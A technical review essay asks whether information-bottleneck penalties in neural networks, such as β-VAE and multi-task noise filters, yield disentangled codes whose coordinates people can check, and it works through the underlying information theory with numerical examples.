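# Do information-bottleneck penalties yield disentangled representations that people can check?

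## What the penalty charges for, and what it would mean to check a code

An information bottleneck limits how much information a system can pass on about what it has observed. In machine learning, the limit is usually a penalty added to the loss, the quantity that training minimises. The penalty grows with the amount of information that a neural network's internal code carries about its input. The idea dates from 1999, and engineers have used it mainly to make networks generalise better and to make them harder to fool with doctored inputs. Some researchers argue that penalising every bit will also lead the network to store separate things in separate places, especially when one code has to serve several tasks, and that a person can then look up what each task uses. Others reply that the penalty limits how much information the network sends but does not determine what any part of the code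 means.

The disagreement depends on exactly what the information-bottleneck term penalizes and what a person would have to show before saying that a code passed a check, both of which are easy to state imprecisely.

### A particle with a mass and a charge

In *Operationally meaningful representations of physical systems in neural networks*, Poulsen Nautrup, Metger and colleagues (2020) give the example of a particle that physicists describe by its mass m and charge q. The network's encoder compresses a long record of measurements into a short internal code made up of a few numbers, called coordinates. A decoder uses some or all of the code to produce the answer to one task. For example, one decoder may have to answer a question that depends only on the mass, and another a question that depends only on the charge.

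Physicists could store m+q and m−q instead of the mass m and the charge q. The pair would hold the same information, but answering a question about the mass would then require both numbers, and almost no sensible question can be answered from m+q alone. Poulsen Nautrup and colleagues give this reason for preferring mass and charge as the coordinates.

To count the information, suppose the mass is 1, 2, 3 or 4, the charge is 0 or 1, and the record also reflects one of eight starting positions, which no task involves. Suppose too that the three are independent and that each one's possible values are equally likely. Identifying the mass then takes two yes-or-no questions, the charge one and the position three, so the record holds 6 bits in all.

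### Rate, distortion and relevance

Mutual information puts this count on a general footing. For an input X and a code T,

I(X;T) = Σ p(x,t) · log₂ [ p(x,t) / (p(x) p(t)) ].

The fraction compares how often an input and a code value occur together with how often they would if they were unrelated, and the sum averages its logarithm over all pairs. Logarithms to base 2 give the result in bits. The value is zero exactly when input and code are independent. Goldfeld and Polyanskiy (2020) point out in *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* that any one-to-one relabelling of either variable leaves the value unchanged. For example, a code that lists mass and charge and a code that lists m+q and m−q both carry 3 bits about the particle's record.

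I(X;T) is the rate of the code. The name comes from the theory of lossy compression, where the rate is the average number of bits per message that a sender needs to specify a codeword without confusion. Rate-distortion theory studies what a lower rate costs. One first chooses a distortion function, which says how bad it is to let a given codeword stand for a given input, and then asks for the smallest rate that keeps the average distortion at or below some level D:

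R(D) = min I(X;T), over all encoders whose average distortion is at most D.

An input can be encoded in fewer bits if more distortion is allowed. But Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999) argue in *The information bottleneck method* that someone has to choose the distortion function, and that this choice already decides which features of the input matter. In their example, a transcript of speech takes orders of magnitude fewer bits than the sound wave and keeps every word, but nobody can write down the correct distortion function for sound as people perceive it.

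They therefore let a second variable, the target Y, decide what is relevant. For speech recognition Y is the transcript, and for identifying the speaker it is the speaker's name. The encoder should then minimise

I(X;T) − β · I(T;Y),

where β is a number that the designer picks. At β = 0 the best encoder maps every input to the same point, and as β grows the code may become arbitrarily detailed.

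In this original form, β multiplies the prediction term, so a large β means little compression. Alemi, Fischer and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck*, put β on the rate instead and maximise I(T;Y) − β · I(X;T), so a large β means strong compression. Most work on neural networks follows them. Tavakoli and Bose (2026), in *What Should an Information Bottleneck Encoder Learn?*, keep the original β and write λ = 1/β for the weight on the rate. A reader comparing two papers has to check first which convention each uses, since increasing β can mean either more or less compression.

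In either form, the objective contains the code only as a whole, with no term for individual coordinates. The exact rate does not favor m and q over m+q and m−q.

### Sufficient and minimal codes

The objective does aim for a code that is sufficient and minimal, in the statistical sense. A code T is sufficient for a target Y if it keeps all the information the input X has about Y, so that I(T;Y) = I(X;Y). No code can do better, because processing cannot create information. A sufficient code is minimal if it keeps no other information, so that I(X;T) = I(T;Y). For the task of naming the charge, a code consisting of mass and charge is sufficient but not minimal, because it carries 3 bits and the task needs only 1. The charge alone is sufficient and minimal.

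Codes with both properties often do not exist. If the input determines only the probabilities of the target's values, a code that preserves those probabilities generally has to carry more bits about the input than it provides about the target. *To Compress or Not to Compress* (2023), a review of information theory in self-supervised learning, notes that most distributions have no exact minimal sufficient statistic and presents the bottleneck as a response to this difficulty. The bottleneck objective relaxes the requirement and lets the designer trade some prediction for compression.

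Researchers disagree about how good this trade-off is. In *Disentangled Information Bottleneck*, Pan, Niu and colleagues (2020) argue that the objective can never reach the minimal sufficient code, because any increase in β (here the weight on the rate) strictly lowers prediction. This cannot be true of the exact objective in general. Suppose the input X fully determines the label Y. A code T never carries more information about Y than about X, so the loss −I(T;Y) + β · I(X;T) cannot fall below −(1−β) · H(Y), where H(Y) is the number of bits needed to specify the label. A code that copies the label and drops everything else reaches this minimum for every β between 0 and 1. When trained networks lose accuracy under a mild penalty, the first place to look for the cause is how they approximate the objective.

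### Why the penalty is not quite the rate

Computing the rate requires p(t), the frequency of each code value averaged over all possible inputs. Nobody can compute that average for images or text. Alemi and colleagues name two exceptions, when all the variables are discrete and when they are jointly Gaussian, but both are too narrow for most uses of neural networks.

A network without noise raises a different problem. As Goldfeld and Polyanskiy explain, with the usual smooth activations, such a network can encode the whole input in arbitrarily fine variations of the code. The rate is then either infinite or equal to the full information in the input, whatever the network has learned, so a penalty cannot reduce it. Bottleneck encoders therefore add random noise. For each input, the encoder produces a mean μ and a spread σ for each coordinate, and the decoder receives the mean plus a random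 error of that spread.

For the unknown p(t), the variational bound substitutes a distribution r(t) that the designer can write down, called the prior. The penalty is then the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the encoder's output to the prior, averaged over inputs. This divergence measures the extra bits one would spend, on average, by encoding draws from one distribution with a scheme built for another, and it is zero only when the two agree. The substitution has a known price. Since

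log [p(t|x) / r(t)] = log [p(t|x) / p(t)] + log [p(t) / r(t)],

averaging both sides gives

average penalty = I(X;T) + KL( p(t) ‖ r(t) ).

Tavakoli and Bose prove the identity in two lines, and *The Diffusion Encoder* (2026) states it for the variational autoencoder, a network that learns to reconstruct its input from a noisy code. The penalty is the rate plus the mismatch between the prior and p(t), the distribution of codes the network produces. It therefore equals the rate only if the prior matches p(t) exactly, and otherwise exceeds the rate. When the prior treats the code's coordinates as independent, the mismatch also includes any dependence among them.

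Designers either fix the prior or train it. Alemi and colleagues fix it as a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1 in every coordinate. Machado de Freitas, Berg and colleagues (2022), in *Compressed Hierarchical Representations for Multi-Task Learning and Task Clustering*, learn the prior's variances, which tightens the bound. They found that learning the means too was unnecessary and that training was more stable with the means held at zero.

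Naming one of ten handwritten digits takes log₂ 10, or about 3.32 bits. In an experiment on this task, Alemi and colleagues got their lowest error, 1.13%, with β, the weight on the rate, at 0.001. The same architecture without the penalty had an error of 1.38%. Their best results came with β between 0.001 and 0.01, where the penalty was on the order of 10 to 100 bits. Either the codes kept far more information than naming the digit requires or the bound overstated the rate, and the published figures do not distinguish between the two. Above a β of about 0.01, the error rose sharply because the code no longer carried the 3.32 bits. With noiseless labels, the exact objective would tolerate any β below 1, so the rise at such a small β must come from the bound, the restricted form of the networks or the difficulty of training them.

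### The Gaussian formula, and from noise to bits

With Gaussian noise and a Gaussian prior the divergence has a closed form. For one coordinate, where the encoder outputs mean μ and spread σ and the prior has mean ν and spread ξ, the penalty for one input is

log(ξ/σ) + (σ² + (μ−ν)²) / (2ξ²) − 1/2.

The first term charges for precision. It grows as the noise becomes narrow relative to the prior, and each halving of σ adds one bit to it. The part with (μ−ν)² charges for placing this input's mean far from the prior's centre, which is what an encoder must do to make inputs distinguishable. The part with σ² charges for noise that is wide relative to the prior. The final −1/2 brings the sum to zero when the encoder's output and the prior coincide, which is to say when the coordinate reveals nothing about the input. With natural logarithms the result is in nats, and dividing by 0.693 converts it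 to bits. (Machado de Freitas and colleagues print the first term as log(ξ²/σ²), which is twice the correct value. The special case for a unit prior in *The Diffusion Encoder* agrees with the form above.)

The true rate of such a coordinate has a simpler expression. *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE* (2018) treats each coordinate as a separate noisy channel, like a telephone line with static on it. If the signal, meaning the variation of μ from input to input, is itself Gaussian, the line carries

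½ · log₂ (1 + signal variance / noise variance) bits,

the one-coordinate case of the result that Tavakoli and Bose state for Gaussian data. The table works this out for a signal with mean 0 and variance 1. Its third column gives the part of the signal's variance that even the best decoder cannot recover. The last two give the average penalty from the Gaussian formula, with the prior fixed at variance 1 and with a learned prior at its best setting, where ξ² equals signal variance plus noise variance.

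| Noise variance | Rate | Signal variance lost | Penalty, fixed prior | Penalty, learned prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 3.33 bits | 1% | 3.33 bits | 3.33 bits |
| 1 | 0.5 bit | 50% | 0.72 bit | 0.5 bit |
| 100 | 0.007 bit | 99% | 68.8 bits | 0.007 bit |

At a noise variance of 0.01, one coordinate could in principle carry enough information to identify a handwritten digit. At 100, it carries almost none. The bottom row also shows how much the penalty depends on the prior. With a fixed prior of variance 1, an encoder that blocked a coordinate by adding this much noise would incur a penalty of almost 69 bits, even though the coordinate conveyed almost nothing. Training under such a prior instead shrinks the coordinate's signal towards zero and lets the noise variance settle near 1, where the penalty vanishes. If this happens to every coordinate, the encoder ignores its input, a failure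 that researchers call posterior collapse.

The number of bits that get through depends only on the ratio of signal variance to noise variance. Noise of variance 100 blocks a signal of variance 1, but it lets through 3.33 bits of a signal of variance 10,000, the same as in the top row. Noise filters add random noise, with learned variances, to each coordinate of a code before a given task receives it. Machado de Freitas and colleagues give each task its own filter over one shared code and use the learned variances to infer which coordinates the task uses. That inference also requires knowing the scale of the signal in each coordinate.

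The conversion also depends on the shape of the signal's distribution. It is exact for Gaussian signals and gives an upper limit for other signals of the same variance. For example, a coordinate that takes the values +1 and −1 equally often has variance 1, but it can carry at most one bit, however low the noise.

### What counts as disentangled

In this literature, a factor is an underlying property that varies between inputs, such as the mass of a particle or the colour of a fruit. A code is disentangled if each coordinate represents one factor and each factor is represented by one coordinate. *Rethinking Disentanglement under Dependent Factors of Variation* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2024) recounts that some authors have required only the first condition, that changing a coordinate should correspond to a change in a single factor, while others have required only the second, that changing a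 factor should change a single coordinate. Later definitions required both, and also required the code to retain all the information about the factors.

The word "disentangled" is often used for a weaker property, block separation. A code is block-separated if different groups of coordinates belong to different tasks or factors, even if the coordinates within a group are mixed. If one decoder needs mass (m) and charge (q) and another needs the starting position, a code that stores m+q, m−q and the position is block-separated by task but not disentangled. Machado de Freitas and colleagues call two tasks disentangled when each relies on its own half of the code, which is block separation. Pan and colleagues use the word for a split between what is relevant to the label and what is not. *Multi-Task Variational Information Bottleneck* (2020) uses it most loosely, calling the learned code disentangled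 because it comes from a variational bottleneck, without placing any condition on its coordinates.

Correlated factors are also a problem for the strict definition, which allows a disentangled coordinate to carry information about only one factor. Almudévar and Ortega give the example of fruit. Banana-shaped things are mostly yellow, so a coordinate that records only shape, and records it perfectly, still carries a good deal of information about colour. The strict definition therefore rules out any faithful shape coordinate.

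They repair the definition with the two notions from statistics. They divide the coordinates into groups, one for each factor, and treat each factor as a separate target. The code is disentangled if every group is minimal and sufficient for its factor. Minimality now means that once the true shape is known, the shape group reveals nothing more about the colour, the background or anything else in the picture. The shape group may carry information about yellow only because bananas are usually yellow, so it must not distinguish a green banana from a yellow one. Sufficiency means that the shape group alone contains as much information about shape as the whole picture does. When every group has a single coordinate, this is disentanglement in the strict sense, adapted to correlated factors.

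Both properties come in degrees. A coordinate's minimality for a factor is the share of the coordinate's information that is about the factor, and its sufficiency is the share of the factor's information that the coordinate captures. In the particle example, the coordinate m+q carries 2.25 bits, of which 1.25 are about the mass, so its minimality for mass is 0.56. Its sufficiency for mass is 1.25 out of 2 bits, or 0.63, and its sufficiency for charge is only 0.25. A code that stores m and q directly scores 1 on both measures for both factors, though both codes have the same rate of 3 bits.

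Almudévar and Ortega first tested minimality and sufficiency on hand-built codes with four factors of five values each. When the factors were strongly dependent, a perfect code reached the maximum on both scores but not on several established ones. They had set the criteria for success themselves, so this result is mostly a consistency check. Their trials on trained networks are stronger evidence. Across 36 encoders on each of three image datasets, sufficiency remained correlated with how well a simple classifier could predict a factor from one coordinate, even as the factors grew more dependent and the correlations of other scores weakened. However, the method needs the true factors as labels, and it estimates information by sorting values into bins, which becomes unworkable for factors or groups with many dimensions.

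### Three tests for a person

A code is human-checkable if a person can state what a coordinate means and test that statement. None of these definitions mentions such a person. Whoever names the coordinate may have labelled the training examples or studied the finished network. In either case, there are three different things to test.

The content test checks whether a coordinate carries all the information about its named factor and nothing more. Any extra information is leakage. A coordinate named "mass" that holds m+q leaks a quarter of a bit about the charge, and it also fails because it does not determine the mass. Sufficiency and minimality are natural measures of these two requirements. When factors are correlated, the tester has to look for what the coordinate reveals beyond its named factor, because otherwise even a coordinate that held only that factor would seem to leak.

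The intervention test checks whether changing a coordinate changes only the property it stands for. The tester edits the coordinate by hand, runs the decoder and looks at the output. A code can pass the content test and still fail this one, because the content test covers only the encoder. A decoder for colour, for example, could have learned to rely on the shape coordinate, given how well shape predicts colour. Almudévar and Ortega come close to this test when they report that minimality correlates strongly with a score for robustness to interventions, but that score is measured by changing a factor of the input and observing which coordinates move. Concluding from this score that editing a coordinate will alter only one thing in the output also requires a decoder that gives sensible outputs for combinations it has rarely or never met, such as a yellow strawberry.

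The prediction test is whether somebody who knows the coordinate's name can say in advance what a given change will do. Suppose the coordinate for mass stores the values 1, 2, 3 and 4 as 3, 1, 4 and 2. It carries only the mass, and changing it changes only the mass, so it passes the other two tests. But a person who raises the stored value from 1 to 2 will expect a slightly heavier particle and get one twice as heavy, and a further step to 3 gives the lightest of all. Relabelling doesn't change mutual information, so the rate, the minimality and the sufficiency are the same for the scrambled coordinate as for the orderly one. To detect the difference, someone has to ask people to predict what changes to the coordinate will do and record how often they are right.

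## The view that compression alone separates the factors

The most ambitious claim for the bottleneck is that a network trained only to reproduce its inputs, without labels or any other task, will learn one coordinate per factor if the penalty on its code is heavy enough. The exact rate is the same for mixed and separate factors, so something else must favor separate ones. The first researchers to make this claim looked for the cause mainly in the prior, which treats the coordinates as independent. Later work traced most of the preference to the noise that the encoder adds.

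### Turning up the penalty

*Early Visual Concept Learning* (2016) took its motive from neuroscience. It proposed that a network would learn separate visual factors if its inputs varied continuously and if training discouraged redundancy and statistical dependence in the code. Higgins, Matthey and colleagues (2017), in *β-VAE*, turned the idea into a one-number change to the variational autoencoder. Training maximises

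E[log p(x|t)] − β · KL( q(t|x) ‖ N(0, I) ).

The first term measures how well the decoder reproduces the input x from the noisy code t. The second is the bottleneck penalty with a fixed unit prior, multiplied by β. Setting β = 1 gives the ordinary variational autoencoder. Higgins and colleagues hypothesized that if independent factors generate the data, the most efficient code describes each one independently, and they tested this.

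Their main test used dSprites, a data set of 737,280 small black-and-white pictures of a heart, an oval or a square, in every combination of 32 horizontal positions, 32 vertical positions, 6 sizes and 40 rotations. To score each method, they drew pairs of pictures that had the same value for one factor and random values for the others. They averaged the absolute difference between the two pictures' codes over many pairs, and trained a linear classifier to identify the shared factor from this average. Guessing among the four possible factors would give 25% accuracy. The network with β = 4 scored 99.23% and the ordinary autoencoder 61.58%. Principal component analysis, a much older method that finds the directions in which data vary most, scored 84.9%.

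These scores overstate how well the method separates the factors. Higgins and colleagues trained ten copies of each network, scored each copy three times and discarded the lower half of the thirty scores to exclude runs that had diverged. A code can also score well without separating the factors. In the particle code that stores m+q and m−q, both coordinates differ by 0.5 on average when two particles share their mass, and by 1.25 when they share their charge. A linear classifier can tell these cases apart almost perfectly, so this code would score close to 100% even though each coordinate mixes mass and charge.

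Their plots of how each coordinate responds to each factor are better evidence. At β = 4, one coordinate followed horizontal position, another followed vertical position, and a third followed size. Two more coordinates encoded rotation, roughly as its sine and cosine. At β = 1, every coordinate but one mixed at least two factors.

The right β was 4 for the shapes, 5 for pictures of chairs, 20 for computer-generated faces and 250 for photographs of celebrities. The factors were mixed when β was too low, and also when it was too high, because the network then had too little capacity to represent each one separately. Higgins and colleagues recommend choosing β using some labelled examples, or by changing one coordinate at a time and looking at the resulting pictures. Choosing a trained network therefore requires labels or a person's judgement, even though training needs no labels.

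The Ising model represents a magnet as a grid of spins that point up or down. At low temperature the spins either all align or alternate like a checkerboard, depending on the sign of the interaction, and at high temperature they are disordered. Huang, Hu and Yang (2021), in *Learning disentangled representation for classical models*, trained a β-VAE with two coordinates on 100,000 simulated grids. At β = 100, one coordinate followed the overall magnetisation and the other the strength of the checkerboard pattern. At β = 1 and β = 10 the different kinds of grid formed clusters that did not line up with the axes, and at β = 2,000 all the samples collapsed together. Physicists could recognise 100 as the right setting because they had long known the two quantities it separated.

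### A budget that grows

In *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE*, Burgess and colleagues explain why a tight limit on the code's information might separate factors. When the code can carry very little, training favours whatever information most reduces the reconstruction error. For small shapes on a black background this is position, because a shape drawn a few pixels away from its true place gets almost every relevant pixel wrong. As the limit loosens, the extra bits first make the position more precise. Eventually another bit about position reduces the error less than a first bit about size would, and the code starts to include size.

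They tested the order with a simplified network that received the true factors instead of the picture. Each factor had its own channel, with a learned scale and learned noise, and the total penalty had to match a target that rose from 0.5 to 25 nats. Below 5 nats, only the two position channels carried information. The size channel began to carry information at about 6 nats. The reconstructions showed the right shape by 15.4 nats and the right rotation by 23.8 nats.

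These targets measure the penalty, which includes both the rate and any mismatch between the codes and the prior. Picking one of 737,280 combinations takes at most 19.5 bits, or 13.5 nats, so at least 10 of the 23.8 nats must come from the mismatch.

The experiment supports the predicted order of the factors, but it cannot show that a network would separate them, because each factor had its own channel from the start. Burgess and colleagues conjecture that a network would separate them because factors that contribute differently to the reconstruction should be encoded with different precision, and an encoder that adds independent noise to each coordinate can do that only if the factors are in different coordinates.

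They also turned the growing budget into a training method, which maximises

E[log p(x|t)] − γ · | KL( q(t|x) ‖ N(0, I) ) − C |.

The target C rises from 0 to 25 nats over 100,000 training steps, and γ = 1,000 keeps the penalty close to C. On a coloured version of the shapes, the coordinates separately changed position, size, shape, rotation and colour. The reconstructions were also sharper than those produced with a fixed large β. Burgess and colleagues judged the separation from pictures and gave no score for it.

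### Why independent noise selects axes

The conjecture about noise can be checked by hand with two coordinates. Suppose that two independent factors generate a picture and that the code stores each with variance 1. A unit step in the first factor changes the picture by 3, measured as the length of the change across all pixels, and a unit step in the second changes it by 1. The two changes are orthogonal, which means that neither contains any part of the other. If the encoder adds independent noise of spreads s₁ and s₂, the expected squared error that the noise causes is

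9·s₁² + s₂².

When the noise is small, the penalty depends on the noise almost entirely through log s₁ + log s₂, so a given penalty fixes the product P = s₁·s₂. The error is lowest when its two terms are equal, which happens when s₂ = 3s₁, and is then 6P.

Now turn the code by 45°, so that each coordinate holds an equal mixture of the two factors. A unit step in either coordinate changes the picture by √5, and the error becomes

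5·s₁² + 5·s₂²,

which cannot fall below 10P. The turned code holds the same information, and its means lie just as far from the centre of the prior, so the two codes differ only in what the noise does. To bring the error back down to 6P, the encoder would have to shrink P to 0.6 of its value, which adds 0.74 bits to the penalty for every input.

In general, if the two factors change the picture by a and b, the lowest error is 2ab·P for the separated code and (a² + b²)·P for the code turned by 45°. The second error is larger unless a = b, in which case every angle gives the same error and the noise does not determine the axes.

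The shape of the noise explains the result. Independent noise scatters each code over an ellipse with axes along the coordinates. The error is smallest when the ellipse is narrow in the direction that affects the picture most and wide in the other. If the code is rotated so that each coordinate mixes the factors, the encoder must tilt the ellipse to achieve this, which requires correlated noise. If the encoder may correlate its noise, the rotated code is just as good as the separated one.

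Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius (2018), in *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)*, worked out this mechanism for nonlinear networks. They prove that, for a fixed penalty, the error from the noise is lowest when the decoder is locally orthogonal, meaning that small steps in different coordinates change the output in orthogonal directions. Principal component analysis also picks orthogonal directions, which it ranks by how much of the variation they explain. The title includes "by accident" because engineers had adopted independent noise to make the computation easier.

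The proof simplifies by treating the decoder as linear around each input and assuming that training has already divided the coordinates into precise ones and ones that carry only noise. The second assumption held for at least 90% of training time in the paper's experiments.

Rolínek and colleagues then tested the explanation by allowing correlated noise in the encoder. On dSprites, the β-VAE with independent noise scored 0.33 on a disentanglement measure that runs from 0 to 1, and the version with correlated noise scored 0.12. An autoencoder without noise scored 0.09. The decoder's distance from orthogonality rose from 0.76 to 1.73 with correlated noise, close to the 1.86 of a random decoder. The comparison supports the explanation, although 0.33 is far from one factor per coordinate.

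### Nuisances and total correlation

Achille and Soatto reached the bottleneck from another direction, in *Information Dropout* (2016), and later work. They ask what a minimal code has to leave out. A nuisance is anything that affects the input but is independent of the target. If the target is the pair of mass and charge, the particle's starting position is a nuisance. Write Y for the target and N for the nuisance. The code T depends on both only through the input X, so

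I(X;T) ≥ I(T;Y,N) = I(T;N) + I(T;Y|N) ≥ I(T;N) + I(T;Y).

The last step holds because Y and N are independent, so that knowing the nuisance cannot reduce what the code reveals about the target. Rearranged, this gives

I(T;N) ≤ I(X;T) − I(T;Y).

If a code is sufficient and minimal, the right-hand side is zero. The code therefore contains no information about the starting position, even though nobody labelled that position as irrelevant.

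The argument establishes what the code leaves out but not how it arranges the rest. The code (m, q) and the code (m+q, m−q) are both minimal. This is the point at which Achille and Soatto add a separate penalty on total correlation,

TC(T) = KL( p(t) ‖ p(t₁) · p(t₂) · … ),

which measures how far the coordinates are from being independent of one another. For (m, q) it is zero. For (m+q, m−q) it is 1.5 bits, because each coordinate has an entropy of 2.25 bits and the pair has only 3.

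The nuisance half of the argument offers little support for separation without labels. When the task is to reconstruct the input, the input is its own target and nothing in it counts as a nuisance. Total correlation does carry over, because the β-VAE penalty already contains it. With a prior r that treats the coordinates as independent, the mismatch between codes and prior splits in two:

average penalty = I(X;T) + TC(T) + Σ KL( p(tᵢ) ‖ r(tᵢ) ).

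FactorVAE and β-TCVAE put extra weight on the middle term, total correlation. For several years, many researchers regarded this term as the main cause of separation. *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer, 2026) argues that it cannot be the whole cause. Normalizing flows, which are networks that map data invertibly to a code, are subject to the same penalty on total correlation when trained with the same prior, but in their standard form they do not separate factors.

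This is again because two independent Gaussian coordinates with the same variance stay independent when rotated by any angle, so total correlation stays at zero. The same can happen with factors that have other distributions, because a flexible network can first stretch each factor until it is Gaussian and then rotate the result.

### Theory and tests since 2024

Allen (2024), in *Disentanglement as Identifiable Pushforward Factorisation*, replaces the earlier approximations with an exact condition. In a variational autoencoder with Gaussian noise and a decoder d, the best noise covariance Σ for an input x satisfies

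Σ⁻¹ = I + (1/βσ²) · E[ JᵀJ − (x − d(t))ᵀH ].

Here σ² is the variance of output errors in the decoder's model, and J and H contain the decoder's first and second derivatives with respect to the coordinates. An off-diagonal entry of JᵀJ is zero when its two coordinates change the output in orthogonal directions. Independent noise makes Σ diagonal, so the two sides can be equal only if the off-diagonal entries on the right-hand side average to zero.

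Separation requires more than agreement on average. Allen defines disentanglement by statistical independence and proves that a decoder achieves it exactly when two conditions hold. Different coordinates must change the output in orthogonal directions, and the strength of each coordinate's effect must not depend on the others. Even simple pictures can violate the second condition. For example, changing a disc's brightness alters more pixels when the disc is large, so the effect of brightness depends on size.

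Independent noise encourages both conditions only on average and only near codes that the encoder produces, and it encourages the second only approximately. Allen suggests that these gaps may be why variational autoencoders separate factors unreliably in practice, a problem that Locatello and colleagues found in 2019.

Compression also plays a part under this condition, because a larger β widens the noise. The pressure towards orthogonal directions then acts over a larger region around each code, and the regions of neighbouring inputs overlap. On dSprites, averaged over five runs, Allen found that disentanglement broadly rose with β when the noise was independent and showed no clear trend when the encoder could correlate it. Starting at β = 1 and reducing it to 0.001 during training gave good separation and sharp images. This schedule loosens the limit on information over time, much as the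 growing budget used in 2018 did.

In a related test, Simon and colleagues kept the β-VAE objective, including its pressure against total correlation, but replaced the independent Gaussian noise with a more flexible distribution built from a normalizing flow. The table gives their average DCI scores over ten runs on dSprites and on 3DShapes, a set of simple rendered scenes. DCI measures how far each coordinate is useful for predicting only one factor, and its maximum is 1.

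| Model | Noise | Extra weight on total correlation | dSprites | 3DShapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β-VAE | independent | no | 0.19 | 0.53 |
| FactorVAE | independent | yes | 0.25 | 0.68 |
| β-TCVAE | independent | yes | 0.30 | 0.65 |
| β-FlowVAE | flexible | no | 0.10 | 0.18 |

Flexible noise lowered the score by about half on one data set and two thirds on the other. The gains from extra weight on total correlation are harder to interpret because scores varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.30 for the β-VAE on 3DShapes. A flow also changes more than the correlation of the noise, so the correlated-Gaussian test by Rolínek and colleagues is the cleaner comparison. Both tests showed an effect in the same direction.

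Simon and colleagues conclude that separation needs both orthogonal directions and a constraint on how the factors are distributed. The position of a shape on a square canvas illustrates this. Horizontal and vertical position affect the picture about equally, and they always received equal shares of the budget in the 2018 test of the growing budget, so unequal effects cannot explain why networks tend to find upright axes rather than diagonal ones. Upright axes satisfy both requirements. Diagonal axes also give orthogonal changes, but if the shape is equally likely to be anywhere on the square, the two diagonal coordinates depend on each other, because near a corner an extreme value of one leaves almost no room for the other to vary. Stretching the positions into Gaussians and then rotating them removes this dependence, but the changes are then no longer orthogonal over most of the canvas.

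They also prove a version for factors that depend on each other, provided that every combination of their values can occur and the true process that generates the data is orthogonal. Nobody can confirm the second assumption for photographs without already knowing the factors.

To test the theory, Simon and colleagues added a penalty on non-orthogonal directions to normalizing flows and trained them on synthetic data with three, six or nine factors. Across 720 trained models, flows without this penalty fitted the data but did not recover the factors, while those with it often came close to recovering all of them, whether or not the factors were independent. A flow is invertible, so its code keeps everything in the input, and its training does not penalize the rate. In a variational autoencoder, the bottleneck penalty matters because it stops training from shrinking the noise to zero, and the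 noise favours orthogonal directions. When the designer penalizes non-orthogonal directions directly, the factors can separate without compression.

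## The view that separate tasks separate the factors

What a method learns from the inputs alone depends on how those inputs are distributed. If the heavier particles in an experimenter's data also tended to have more charge, mass and charge would be correlated, and a penalty that favours independent coordinates would no longer favour storing them separately. Poulsen Nautrup and colleagues, who gave the example of mass and charge, want a criterion that does not depend on the distribution of the inputs. They propose separating quantities by how they are used, so mass and charge belong in different coordinates because some experiments depend on only one of them.

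The same group had already built SciNet, a network that answered questions about physical systems. *Discovering physical concepts with neural networks* (2018) describes an encoder that compresses the observations and a decoder that receives the code together with a question. The code was meant to hold only what the questions required, but training still relied on statistical independence to separate its coordinates, as in the β-VAE. The newer proposal uses several decoders and penalizes the network for what it sends to each.

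### Counting what each decoder receives

The proposal treats the networks as agents that communicate. Each decoder must predict the outcome of a different experiment from the coordinates the encoder sends it, and training should minimize the number of coordinates sent while keeping the predictions accurate.

Suppose one decoder needs the mass m and another needs the charge q. A code that stores m and q sends one coordinate to each decoder, for two transmissions in total, while a code that stores m+q and m−q must send both coordinates to each, for four. With the four masses and two charges of the earlier example, the decoders receive 3 bits in total from the separate code and 6 bits from the mixed one, although both codes have the same rate. A penalty on what each decoder receives can therefore favor the separate code.

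Separate tasks can also determine the axes in a case where the noise in a β-VAE does not. Suppose mass and charge are independent Gaussian quantities with variance 1 that matter equally, and each decoder must recover one of them with an error variance of at most 0.01. A code that keeps mass and charge separate sends each decoder one coordinate with noise variance 0.01, which takes 3.33 bits per decoder. If the code is rotated by 45°, each decoder needs both coordinates at the same precision, because the error variance for mass is then the average of the two noise variances. The total doubles from 6.7 to 13.3 bits.

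Poulsen Nautrup and colleagues call a code operationally meaningful for a set of experiments if it is sufficient, minimal and efficiently communicable. A code is sufficient if a decoder for each experiment can predict the outcome from it. A sufficient code is minimal if no other sufficient code has fewer coordinates. It is efficiently communicable if no other sufficient code allows a smaller total Σ dᵢ, where dᵢ is the number of coordinates that decoder i receives. The statistical sense of "minimal" counts bits rather than coordinates, and the two counts can differ widely because a single real number can in principle hold any number of digits.

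Minimality and efficient communication can also conflict. Suppose a third decoder needs m+q. A code with two coordinates, m and q, requires four transmissions. Adding m+q as a third coordinate reduces the transmissions to three, but the code is then no longer minimal. No code satisfies the definition as written here, and what a network learns will depend on how heavily the designer weights each condition.

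### From switches to noise

The encoder turns the record of the system into a code with a generous number of coordinates. In the version of the paper published in 2022, a global filter then removes the coordinates that no decoder needs. Each decoder has a filter of its own, which passes on some of the remaining coordinates. The decoder also receives a question, meaning the known settings of its experiment, such as the speed of a projectile. From the filtered code and the question it predicts an answer, and training compares this with the correct one. The loss is a weighted sum of

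- the squared errors of all the answers,
- the number of coordinates that pass the global filter, and
- the number of coordinates that each decoder's filter passes, added up over the decoders.

Only the decoder receives the question. If each decoder always received the same question, the encoder could compute the answer and send that single number. Because the projectile's speed varies and the encoder does not receive it, the encoder has to send something useful at every speed, such as the mass.

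Gradient descent cannot train a filter that is either on or off. It estimates how a very slight change to each adjustable number in the network would change the loss, then moves each number in the direction that lowers the loss. A very slight change almost never flips a switch that has a threshold, so the loss stays the same and the estimated slope is zero, which gives no direction to move in. At the threshold itself the loss jumps, so there is no slope there either.

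Poulsen Nautrup and colleagues therefore replace each switch with a noise filter, which hides a coordinate under heavy noise instead of switching it off. If the encoder outputs the value μ for a coordinate, the decoder receives

μ + σ·ε,

where ε is a fresh random draw from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. Unlike the spread in a β-VAE, σ is a learned number that does not depend on the input. Since the received value changes smoothly with σ, gradient descent can adjust it. The network stores log σ, which can take any value, whereas σ itself has to stay positive.

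In place of the number of coordinates passed, the loss now contains

−Σ log σ,

summed over the coordinates of each filter. This is the part of the Gaussian bottleneck penalty that charges for precision, without the parts that depend on the signal or on the prior.

A small calculation shows how the two pressures settle. Suppose that a decoder's answer changes by s when a coordinate changes by 1, and keep s fixed. Noise of variance σ² then adds s²σ² to the expected squared error. If the filter loss has weight λ, training minimises

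s²σ² − λ · ln σ,

which is lowest at σ² = λ/(2s²). Take λ = 0.02 and a coordinate of variance 1. If the answer depends strongly on the coordinate, with s = 1, the noise variance settles at 0.01 and the filter passes 3.33 bits. At s = 0.1 the noise variance is 1 and half a bit gets through. At s = 0.01 it is 100, and the filter passes almost nothing.

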